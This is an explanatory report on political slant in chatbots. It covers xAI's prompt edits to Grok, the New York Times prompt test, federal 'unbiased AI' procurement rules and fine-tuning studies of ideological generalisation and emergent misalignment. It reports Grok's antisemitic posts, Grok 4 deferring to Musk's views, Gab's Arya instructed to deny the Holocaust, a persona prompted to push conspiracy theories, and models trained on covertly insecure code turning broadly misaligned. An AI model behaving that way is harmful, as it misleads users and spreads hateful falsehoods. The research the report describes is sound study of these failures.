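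However, the code change can't explain anything Grok wrote before the night of July 7. iAfrica reported partisan talking points and antisemitic stereotypes in Grok's replies soon after Musk's July 4 announcement. It doesn't give the time of each reply, but any written before the code change need another cause, and the published lines are the obvious candidate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also describes antisemitic comments that appeared without clear user prompting, and echoing is a weaker explanation for those.

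The two explanations also overlap. Both sets of instructions were active for most of the episode, and the old set encouraged Grok to offend "politically correct" people and, according to The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*, told it to be "maximally based". So even if xAI is right about the code, anti-woke wording was part of the cause. xAI didn't say in its statement whether its ablations included the July 6 lines, so the old instructions may have caused Grok's behavior alone or only in combination with the new ones.

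Outsiders can't easily settle this. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people isn't in the history of Grok's published prompts (Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was adding prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new version automatically. It is also unclear who wrote the old instructions, when Grok had last used them, and why the code change brought them back.

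It is also unclear what xAI knew beforehand. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, members of Congress from both parties asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had released the updates (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025). xAI has since deleted the old instructions and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

### The rewrites of July 11 and July 15

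On July 11, xAI rewrote the prompt to ask Grok for more independence and warn it against "blindly" trusting the mainstream media and other secondary sources. On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes a different revision after the incident. In that version, xAI kept the permission but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and told Grok to assume that X users, as well as the media, were biased. The accounts may differ because xAI was using several prompts at once. It had removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but included it in the prompt for Grok 4, a newer model released on July 9.

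On some controversial questions, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinion before answering, although no published instruction called for this. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. When asked whom "one" should support, it consulted a range of sources and set out arguments for both sides, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) explains.

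AFP found that Grok didn't cite Musk in most cases. But when a user asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts. It found no mention of the election in his latest posts, yet still warned that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's policies "could conflict with Elon's vision".

Willison thought Grok treated Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave largely the same explanation in a July 15 statement, quoted by Willison (2025). It said that when a user asked Grok what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

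xAI added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the model itself. That would be the more thorough remedy, because an instruction only tells the model not to act on a connection it has already learned to make.

The July 8 posts also affected Grok 4. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler. xAI then instructed Grok not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

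### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested how far xAI's prompts moved Grok's politics overall, which screenshots of single answers can't show. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They used Grok's API, which lets programmers send questions directly to the model. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) says they analyzed thousands of responses.

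By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData quotes these figures from the newspaper's summary, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes the same split.

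At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, for a net shift to the right. Some answers may have moved left because an instruction to think independently can give more weight to whatever slant the model picked up in training, which on social issues was probably to the left.

Some of Grok's answers changed sharply. Under the July 6 prompt, it reversed its account of which side had been more violent. On July 8 it said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were scientifically only two. The answer to how many genders there are depends partly on what "gender" means, so this reversal isn't simply a factual correction.

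Reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those from ChatGPT or Gemini.

This design is strong because the reporters supplied the prompts themselves. Grok's answers on X might change because users ask different things, the news changes, or xAI retrains the model. If the underlying model stayed the same across the reporters' runs, none of these can explain the differences, and the change of prompt is the likely cause. Most of the slant also disappeared in the version without xAI's instructions, which supports this explanation.

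The test can't show which line in a prompt had the effect, since xAI often changed several at once. According to The Decoder, xAI restored the most famous line, which permitted politically incorrect answers, after the July 11 prompt. If so, the rightward shift that the Times measured that day didn't depend on that line. The instruction to distrust mainstream media may have mattered more, but confirming this would require a test that changed one line at a time.

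The test also couldn't recreate everything that happened on X. It used survey questions instead of heated threads, so it couldn't measure how readily Grok echoed extremists. The old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior on July 8 aren't in the published history, so the reporters couldn't have recovered them from it.

The newspaper's results don't establish anyone's motive either, though there is other evidence of it. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of his, as WBUR (2025) reported. Which threat is greatest is partly a matter of values, so the change shifted Grok's slant without clearly making it more or less accurate.

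### Guidance for raters and the published prompt

xAI also tried to shape Grok's politics in training. According to Business Insider's investigation, as summarized by Snoswell, the company told the people who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its onboarding documents said that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. They also said it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

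The rule against giving both sides undeserved merit favors neither party, and Gemini's reply about Musk and Hitler would have broken it. But raters who mostly look for left-wing faults will mostly correct left-wing faults, even if each correction is right. The Times result suggests that such guidance hadn't moved Grok far to the right by the time of the test, because the unprompted version still answered much like its rivals. The guidance may have offset some of the left slant in the training text, but there is no version of Grok without this rating to compare it with.

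A later Grok 4 prompt, which Kröger and Barkett reproduce in full, keeps both ideas from July 6. It tells Grok to search for sources that represent all parties to a controversy, but also to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It permits politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated", without the stricter demand for empirical evidence. Another line lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. The prompt dates from mid-July 2025 or later, because it includes an instruction that xAI added then. xAI changes its prompts often, so Grok may now run on a different one.

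Grok also has more than one set of instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several characters that users could talk to. One included an explicit instruction to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret cabal controls the world. This is an instruction to give inaccurate answers, although a user who chose that character might treat them as entertainment.

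Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes even if a company hides its prompts. Kröger and Barkett adapted a method in which a tester asks a model the same questions many times on two occasions. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the numbers for each occasion, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as the real ones, the program reports a change.

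The researchers tried this on Grok 4 with five questions on subjects such as religion in schools and individual freedom. They compared the published prompt with a version they rewrote to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't, but even a spelling mistake in a prompt can trigger it. It could warn people about a hidden edit like the one on July 7, but someone would still have to read the answers to see whether their political slant had changed.

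## Was the anti-woke swing a reaction to the woke one?

The anti-woke swing was only partly a reaction to the woke one. People on the right were already attacking ChatGPT as liberal, and planning rivals to it, a year before Gemini produced its pictures of historical figures. Those pictures gave them a better-known example, which President Trump later used to justify an order on the AI models that federal agencies may buy. But when researchers at the think tank Brookings tested the mainstream chatbots in 2025, only Grok had clearly moved right, and its maker had nothing to do with Gemini's pictures.

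### The complaints before Gemini

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Musk's tweet equating woke AI with lying followed within weeks. According to *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024), Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, wrote in January 2023 that every language model he had worked with had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Thalen reported at the time, in *‘Based AI’*, that Torba had called on fellow Christians to join an "AI arms race" against tools such as ChatGPT.

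Koblentz-Stenzler, who monitored far-right forums in mid-2023, links this suspicion to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from the people who talked to it. After 4chan users organized to feed it offensive material, Tay began posting slurs and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its release. Many on the far right took this as proof of what they call "Tay's Law", the idea that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its makers stop it. Someone who believes this will see ordinary safety filters as political censorship and can object to them without a mistake like Gemini's.

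Musk's plans also came first. In an interview broadcast on April 17, 2023, he told Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build an alternative to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". He was worried that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He had already formed X.AI Corp. in March. On November 3, xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) introduced the company's chatbot and promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The announcement didn't mention wokeness, and one of its stated aims was to make tools useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views".

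Gab released its own chatbots on January 23, 2024, nine days before Google announced image generation for Bard. They played 81 characters, including Adolf Hitler and a follower of the white supremacist Nick Fuentes who encouraged Holocaust denial, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*. In February 2024, Gilbert reported in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that prompts designed to expose the instructions of Arya, the default chatbot, produced a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". If the list was genuine, Gab was telling Arya to give false answers, rather than trying to remove a left-wing slant and going too far.

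Musk and Torba had been complaining about the political bias of generative AI for more than a year when Gemini's pictures drew attention to it, and both had already released products in response. The pictures certainly brought the bias a much larger audience, though Brookings goes further and writes that it first drew public attention with them.

### What Gemini's pictures added

Musk posted that he was glad Google had "overplayed their hand", because the pictures had made its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all", as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk slams Google's Gemini as 'racist, sexist' amid AI bot wars*. He took the pictures as confirmation of what he already believed, and he also had a competing product to promote.

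xAI had no image generator at that point, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Grok got one in August 2024, and Musk's fans saw it as an anti-woke response to Google's failure, Fortune (2024) reported. This fits the idea of a reaction better than Grok's launch does. But what users praised was mainly the lack of restrictions. They made pictures of Kamala Harris as a dominatrix and Donald Trump as Rambo, and trolls made pictures of Musk taking part in a school shooting. A tool that will draw almost anything isn't necessarily slanted to the right.

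By 2025, Republicans in Washington were pressing the whole industry. In March, Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 tech companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April, it claimed that the leading AI models all lean left and boasted about how the new model compared. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* treats this as part of a surrender to conservative pressure and notes that Meta also ended its US fact-checking program that year.

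The timing fits that reading, but Meta's statement also agreed with published test results such as Rozado's. Meta may have made it to please Republicans, because it was true, or for both reasons, so the statement is weak evidence of a reaction.

### The executive order

The link to Gemini is much clearer in the order Trump signed on July 23, 2025. That day, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

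The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives three examples of the problem without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three match complaints about Gemini, which were then 17 months old. The order doesn't mention that Grok had praised Hitler 15 days before the signing.

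The order tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not take a party's side or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

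The order's definition of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) includes distorted facts and altered images, as well as any "incorporation" of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality or systemic racism. The first principle would rule out a false answer that pleases either side, and the second is worded generally enough to cover right-wing dogmas too. But the order names no conservative idea as a dogma, so an official looking for guidance on what counts as ideological will find only left-wing examples.

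The order could also allow a slanted model. It directs the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company that openly told its model to favour one party might comply with the second principle, although false answers would still violate the first. xAI already publishes most of Grok's prompts, so it could easily use this option.

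Companies can still sell other customers whatever models they like. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

### The rules in late 2026

The budget office (OMB) issued its instructions to agencies on December 11, 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

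For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as those comparing the model's answers to paired prompts from opposite political sides. The guidance sets no minimum score. It also lets each agency decide whether to apply the rules to image generators, so the pictures that Trump used as his first example fall partly outside the mandatory requirements.

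Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Two weeks later, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticized OMB for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves and for requiring changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, and that contract could run on its original terms until about March 2027.

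Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is one of several civil society groups that told OMB that buying or using Grok violates the order. They cited Grok responses that made claims about white genocide or cast doubt on the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding Grok's use anyway, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok reported that the administration had not imposed any.

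This doesn't prove that officials would have treated a left-leaning model differently. xAI had apologized for the July posts and changed the instructions it blamed for them, and an agency could decide that the current model complies with the order. But if the order was meant to keep any ideology out of government AI, Grok was the obvious first case to examine.

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for other agencies, has since retreated from the order's wording. Its March 2026 draft of a standard contract clause named DEI as a prohibited dogma and banned intentional partisan judgments. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft set no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government might consider it ideological for a company to test its model for racial bias, as state laws increasingly require.

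The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful. The clause is a temporary policy, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

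Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they showed how unworkable the requirement had been (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government can still ask for documents about the principles, suspend a model at any time, and run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase means and worried that officials could use it to exclude companies whose content they dislike.

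The Pentagon took the opposite approach. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that on October 20, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for writing both principles into contracts and called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. Buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The order still stands, and OMB's guidance runs until December 11, 2027 unless OMB changes that date. But how strictly a vendor has to prove neutrality depends on which part of the government is buying.

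### Whether the models swung too

All this pressure could have moved the chatbots to the right. To see whether it had, Brookings gave two political quizzes to five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok) and two made for conservative audiences (Arya and Truth Search). The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and scores economic and social views separately. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups that run from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

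The researchers copied the wording of their prompts from Rozado's 2024 study so they could compare results. They put each question in a new chat, collected three answers, and used the most common one, or the middle one if all three differed. When a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to choose one of the options.

Except for Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, as they had in 2024. Llama was among those tested, so Meta's complaint about left-leaning models hadn't visibly changed the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered and always added context about the debate, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. Gemini refused every question, so the quizzes can't measure its slant.

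| Chatbot | Political Compass Test | Pew quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | clearly further right than in 2024 | "establishment liberal", left of centre |
| Arya | furthest right of all the models on both scales | "faith and flag conservative", the furthest right group |
| Truth Search | left of centre on both scales | "outsider left" |

Even Grok's move depends on the quiz used. Brookings attributes the move mostly to fine-tuning, but the New York Times test points to the system prompt, because Grok answered much like its rivals without xAI's editorial instructions. The comparison with 2024 also spans more than one generation of Grok, so some of the change may have come from a new underlying model.

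Arya is the clearest case of a company getting the slant it wanted, at least on a quiz. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But it changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions, sometimes giving three different answers. It also garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". Because the researchers scored only one answer per question, its overall result makes it look more consistent than it was.

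Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine that draws on a wide range of websites. Its owner, Truth Social, seems to have changed little except the sources it cites, and many of those had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, only one of the articles Truth Search cited was about public broadcasting. Others covered the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations. A chatbot can therefore be part of a conservative reaction even if its answers lean left.

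Brookings ran these tests in 2025, before agencies had to write the two principles into their contracts, so the results can't show whether the federal rules have changed any model since then.

The pendulum metaphor also fits neither company well, because a pendulum is one thing that swings both ways. Google went from forcing variety into pictures to avoiding politics. Grok did move from left to right, but Musk had never wanted it to lean left. When he promised a fix in June 2025, he was reacting to his own chatbot's answer, not to Google's pictures.

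### Reactions to Grok's failures

It is unclear whether Grok's failures pushed any other company's model back to the left. The Brookings tests, which came after the July posts, show no sign of a large move, since the other mainstream chatbots that answered leaned left much as before. But the quizzes could easily have missed a small move, and models that already lean left have less room to move further. The critics Hickok describes wanted the government to stop using Grok, which is different from wanting rival companies to change their models.

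Gab did react, and it tried to go further right. According to The Jerusalem Post, Torba called Grok's antisemitic statements "glorious" and "true", described the episode as "the brief liberation of Grok", and used it to promote Gab's own chatbots. On July 12, four days after the posts, Gab began letting X users summon Arya by tagging it, as they already could with Grok. Blue Square Alliance's *Gab AI* reports that Arya has since written tens of thousands of replies there. Gab may have planned the feature before July 8, but Torba's promotion was openly a response to Grok's posts.

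## Why does pushing a model away from one slant overshoot?

Pushing a model away from one slant overshoots when it also changes answers that were already right. Google wanted its image generator to show a variety of people in pictures of football players, but it also did so in pictures of German soldiers. Companies usually notice a slant in a few answers, but they correct it with a general instruction, a set of training examples or a rule about sources, any of which can change answers on other topics.

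Those other answers may not move in the intended direction. xAI's edits moved Grok's answers to the right on many economic questions but to the left on some social ones.

### Instructions without a limit

The instruction "Show a range of people" makes sense for some pictures, but it doesn't specify which ones. A human illustrator would ignore it when drawing the Founding Fathers. Models often still follow instructions where they don't fit, even when the instructions have nothing to do with politics.

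Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied everyday requests, such as not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. When they put such a request in the prompt, models also applied it where it was irrelevant. With the existing methods they tested, the better a model followed a request where it applied, the more its behavior changed where the request didn't apply. So a company that words an instruction more forcefully to make it work will probably cause more side effects.

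The researchers used examples to teach the model the limits of each request. GPT-4 wrote some prompts where the request applied and some near misses where it only seemed to. For a request to answer Python coding questions with code alone, one near miss was a question about whether Python or Julia was more popular for language processing. The researchers then trained the model to change its answers where the request applied and keep its original answers everywhere else. This reduced the unwanted spread by 30%. "A German soldier from 1943" would have been a good near miss for Google's diversity instruction, but someone at Google would have had to think of it.

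Grok's instruction about politically incorrect claims required them to be well substantiated. But a model can follow that requirement only if it can tell which claims are well substantiated, and a slanted model is worse at this. The instruction to match the tone of a post had no limit, so it applied to posts by neo-Nazis as well. eWeek reports that people also accused Grok of insulting Turkey's president, his late mother and Atatürk, the country's founder, none of whom has much to do with American arguments about political correctness.

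### From a few opinions to a whole character

Opinions come in clusters. Someone who wants lower taxes on capital is more likely than average to want longer prison sentences, although neither view implies the other. A language model learns such patterns from its training text, so a few opinions can be enough for it to supply the rest.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens. A model's first training teaches it to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Each new training example then works as evidence about what sort of character the assistant must be to give that answer, a process called persona inference. In one example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, as if the assistant lived in the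 19th century.

Probability theory shows how mild examples can add up. If each of n answers is r times as likely to come from a committed conservative as from a neutral expert, then:

odds of a conservative after training = odds before × rⁿ

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each answer is only 5% more likely to come from the conservative, so r is 1.05. Five answers barely change the odds, but after 200 they have grown about 17,000-fold, to 17 to 1 in favor of the conservative. Real training doesn't multiply odds this way, and the answers in a training set overlap too much to count as independent evidence. But the example shows why no single answer needs to be extreme. It also suggests why the result can overshoot, since the model ends up imitating a whole character, including opinions that nobody put in the training data.

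Much of the evidence for persona inference comes from a more alarming effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which models trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that a person who hides flaws in code is probably not an ethical assistant. The general bad behavior largely disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, presumably because writing it then shows only obedience.

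*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that a character's traits can transfer to the assistant even when the training data consist only of stories about humans. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their theory explains.

A system prompt may have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite work in which the same internal patterns for traits such as "evil" responded to both training data and system prompts. A line telling Grok that it is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" describes a type of person as well as giving Grok permission to offend.

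Single words can be political cues too. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms were in the user's question, so the models may have been imitating the user rather than taking on a character of their own.

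### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested how far a political slant spreads from a narrow topic. They fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers, one with left-leaning answers and one with balanced answers. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favors taxing consumption at low rates, the left-leaning one favors taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. All three are in dry academic prose, and an economist could defend any of them.

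The researchers then asked the models about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and personal relationships. A language model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers compared the scores with those of the original GPT-4.1. On all ten subjects, the right-economics model had moved right and the left-economics model had moved left. The largest shift was 0.32 to the right, on criminal justice. Even answers about vacations and food moved, though answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely did.

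Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation, the spread of a political slant from a narrow set of training examples to unrelated topics. It also appeared when the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, so it doesn't depend on the judge's own politics. The left-economics model chose the left option 84% of the time, compared with 23% for the right-economics model. Both scored within one percentage point of the original model on a math test, so a company that checked only general ability would miss the change.

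Some answers moved much further than the averages did. The researchers asked "What do you think about" eight groups or topics, such as immigrants and women in leadership, 20 times each. The original model never gave an extreme answer, while the right-economics model gave one 28% of the time, for example by claiming inborn differences between racial groups. Its rate ranged from 0% on gay marriage to 70% on Jewish people. The 28% figure is rough because it comes from only eight questions, and its 95% confidence interval is 7% to 48%.

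A model trained on 100 right-coded answers about music gave extreme answers 51% of the time (23% to 80%). Its training answers preferred country to hip-hop and sounded like a working-class American conservative, but they didn't discuss policy. This result fits persona inference quite well, since talking about favorite songs may reveal more about a speaker than giving a technical view on tax does.

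| Training answers | Average shift on ten other subjects | Hard-right test | Hard-left test | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, left | 0.19 left | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.05 right | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Economics, right | 0.20 right | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, right, in assistant tone | 0.13 right | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
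| Music, left | 0.15 left | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Music, right | 0.22 right | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |

The two middle columns show scores from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 on sets of 85 prompts that probe for hard-right or hard-left views. Unlike the open questions, many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer.

Most of the open questions name groups that right-wing extremists attack, which may explain why left-leaning training looks almost harmless in the last column. But on the hard-left test, the left-economics model scored more than three times as high as the original model. When prompted for the best case for violent revolution, it produced the argument that real redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

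Ordinary business material can have the same effect. In another run, the researchers trained the model on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant who focuses on diversity. This training moved the model left on unrelated subjects by 0.15, about 90% of the shift from left-leaning economics. A company could easily train a model on such answers without meaning to change its politics.

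### What complicates the result

Training GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers also moved it right. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-coded implications compared with the model's starting point, but the balanced answers may instead have removed some of its original left slant. On new economics questions, GPT-4.1 started at 0.54, slightly left of the midpoint, and balanced training brought it to 0.50. In a repeat of the experiment with Google's open model Gemma 3, balanced training moved the model from 0.58 to 0.52, further right than right-leaning training did. That looks more like a pull towards the middle than a push to the right, although a language model did the scoring, and the middle of its scale isn't necessarily neutral.

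The balanced model gave no extreme answers to the open questions, but its score on the hard-right test rose to 0.28, the same as the right-economics model's. In a repeat with more answers per prompt, both models were more extreme than the original, and the right-economics model was more extreme than the balanced one.

Right-leaning economics answers raised the hard-left score about as much as the hard-right score, although a simple push to the right should have lowered the hard-left score. The academic tone is the most likely explanation. When the researchers rewrote the same answers in ChatGPT's plain style, the hard-left score fell from 0.31 to 0.14, while the hard-right score hardly changed. So the content seems to have set the political direction, and the academic tone seems to have made the model more likely to argue for whatever extreme position a prompt proposed.

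The plain assistant tone also weakened the spread to other subjects and cut extreme answers to the open questions from 28% to 2%. Most companies want their chatbots to sound like assistants, so the 28% probably overstates how often their chatbots would end up giving extreme answers by accident.

On ordinary political opinions, though, tone made almost no difference. The researchers gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original model was somewhat closer to Democrats. Both right-economics models, academic and plain, fell almost exactly between the parties. A model's average position can therefore fail to reveal an overcorrection. A company using this survey to check for slant would conclude that it had corrected its model by the right amount, even if it had trained the version that gave extreme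 answers to more than a quarter of the open questions.

The tone of training answers can also make a model less accurate, even when every answer is correct. Graham and colleagues rewrote correct food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine and trained a model on it. The model's pushback against dangerous beliefs, such as reasons for skipping medical treatment, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on the same kind of advice in a scientific voice scored 0.82.

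### Prompting with the same examples

To compare fine-tuning with prompting, Graham and colleagues put five of the training answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts the model in the same direction as prompting, but further. On economics, this was true for both sides, and the five answers reproduced most of the shift.

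On other subjects, this was true only of left-leaning examples. They moved the model about 0.15 to the left, compared with 0.21 after fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples had almost no effect on average and moved answers on criminal justice slightly left, although fine-tuning on the full set moved them sharply right. GPT-4.1 leans left by default, which probably weakens the effect of right-leaning examples. A company could use this test to preview the effects of fine-tuning cheaply, but the test might miss a shift to the right.

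How a prompt conveys a slant also affects how much a model's answers change. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Plasticity* that telling a model in its system prompt to take a "left" or "right" position changed most models' yes-or-no answers very little. Giving a list of policy stances also had little effect. Four example answers in the user's prompt changed answers more, especially on economic questions and in larger, newer models. Grok's answers did change with its system prompts, but those prompts gave specific instructions about sources and offensive claims.

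Graham and colleagues also tried to limit the spread by mixing in an equal number of ordinary helpful answers. The left-economics model kept about half its shift and still leaned further left than the original on all ten subjects. The right-economics model kept a clear shift on only two of the ten.

A shift that seems to have gone may still come back in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture with 20% insecure code, and the model behaved well on standard questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 31.2% of the answers were misaligned. They didn't test political slant, but a diluted slant could similarly reappear in answers to questions that look like the original training examples.

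### A character or a political dial

The spread might come from something like an internal left-right dial that many topics share, rather than from persona inference. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a dial in four small open models. They fine-tuned each model to the left and to the right on six topics, then compared the activity of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly in activity between the two versions on every topic.

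The researchers then copied the activity of these "general political neurons" from a right-tuned model into the original model as it answered. Its answers shifted rightward across topics. Copying the activity of neurons that mattered for only one topic mostly changed answers on that topic. However, freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20% on average, so other mechanisms must cause much of the spread.

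Some of Graham and colleagues' results are better explained by a model taking on a character than by it moving along a single left-right scale. A model trained to sound like a snobbish professor of classical music moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment. Neither explanation fits some other results very well. Models trained toward the political right chose to turn right at a fork slightly more often than the original model, and those trained toward the left chose it less often. Conservatives don't prefer right turns, so a simple association between words may explain this result.

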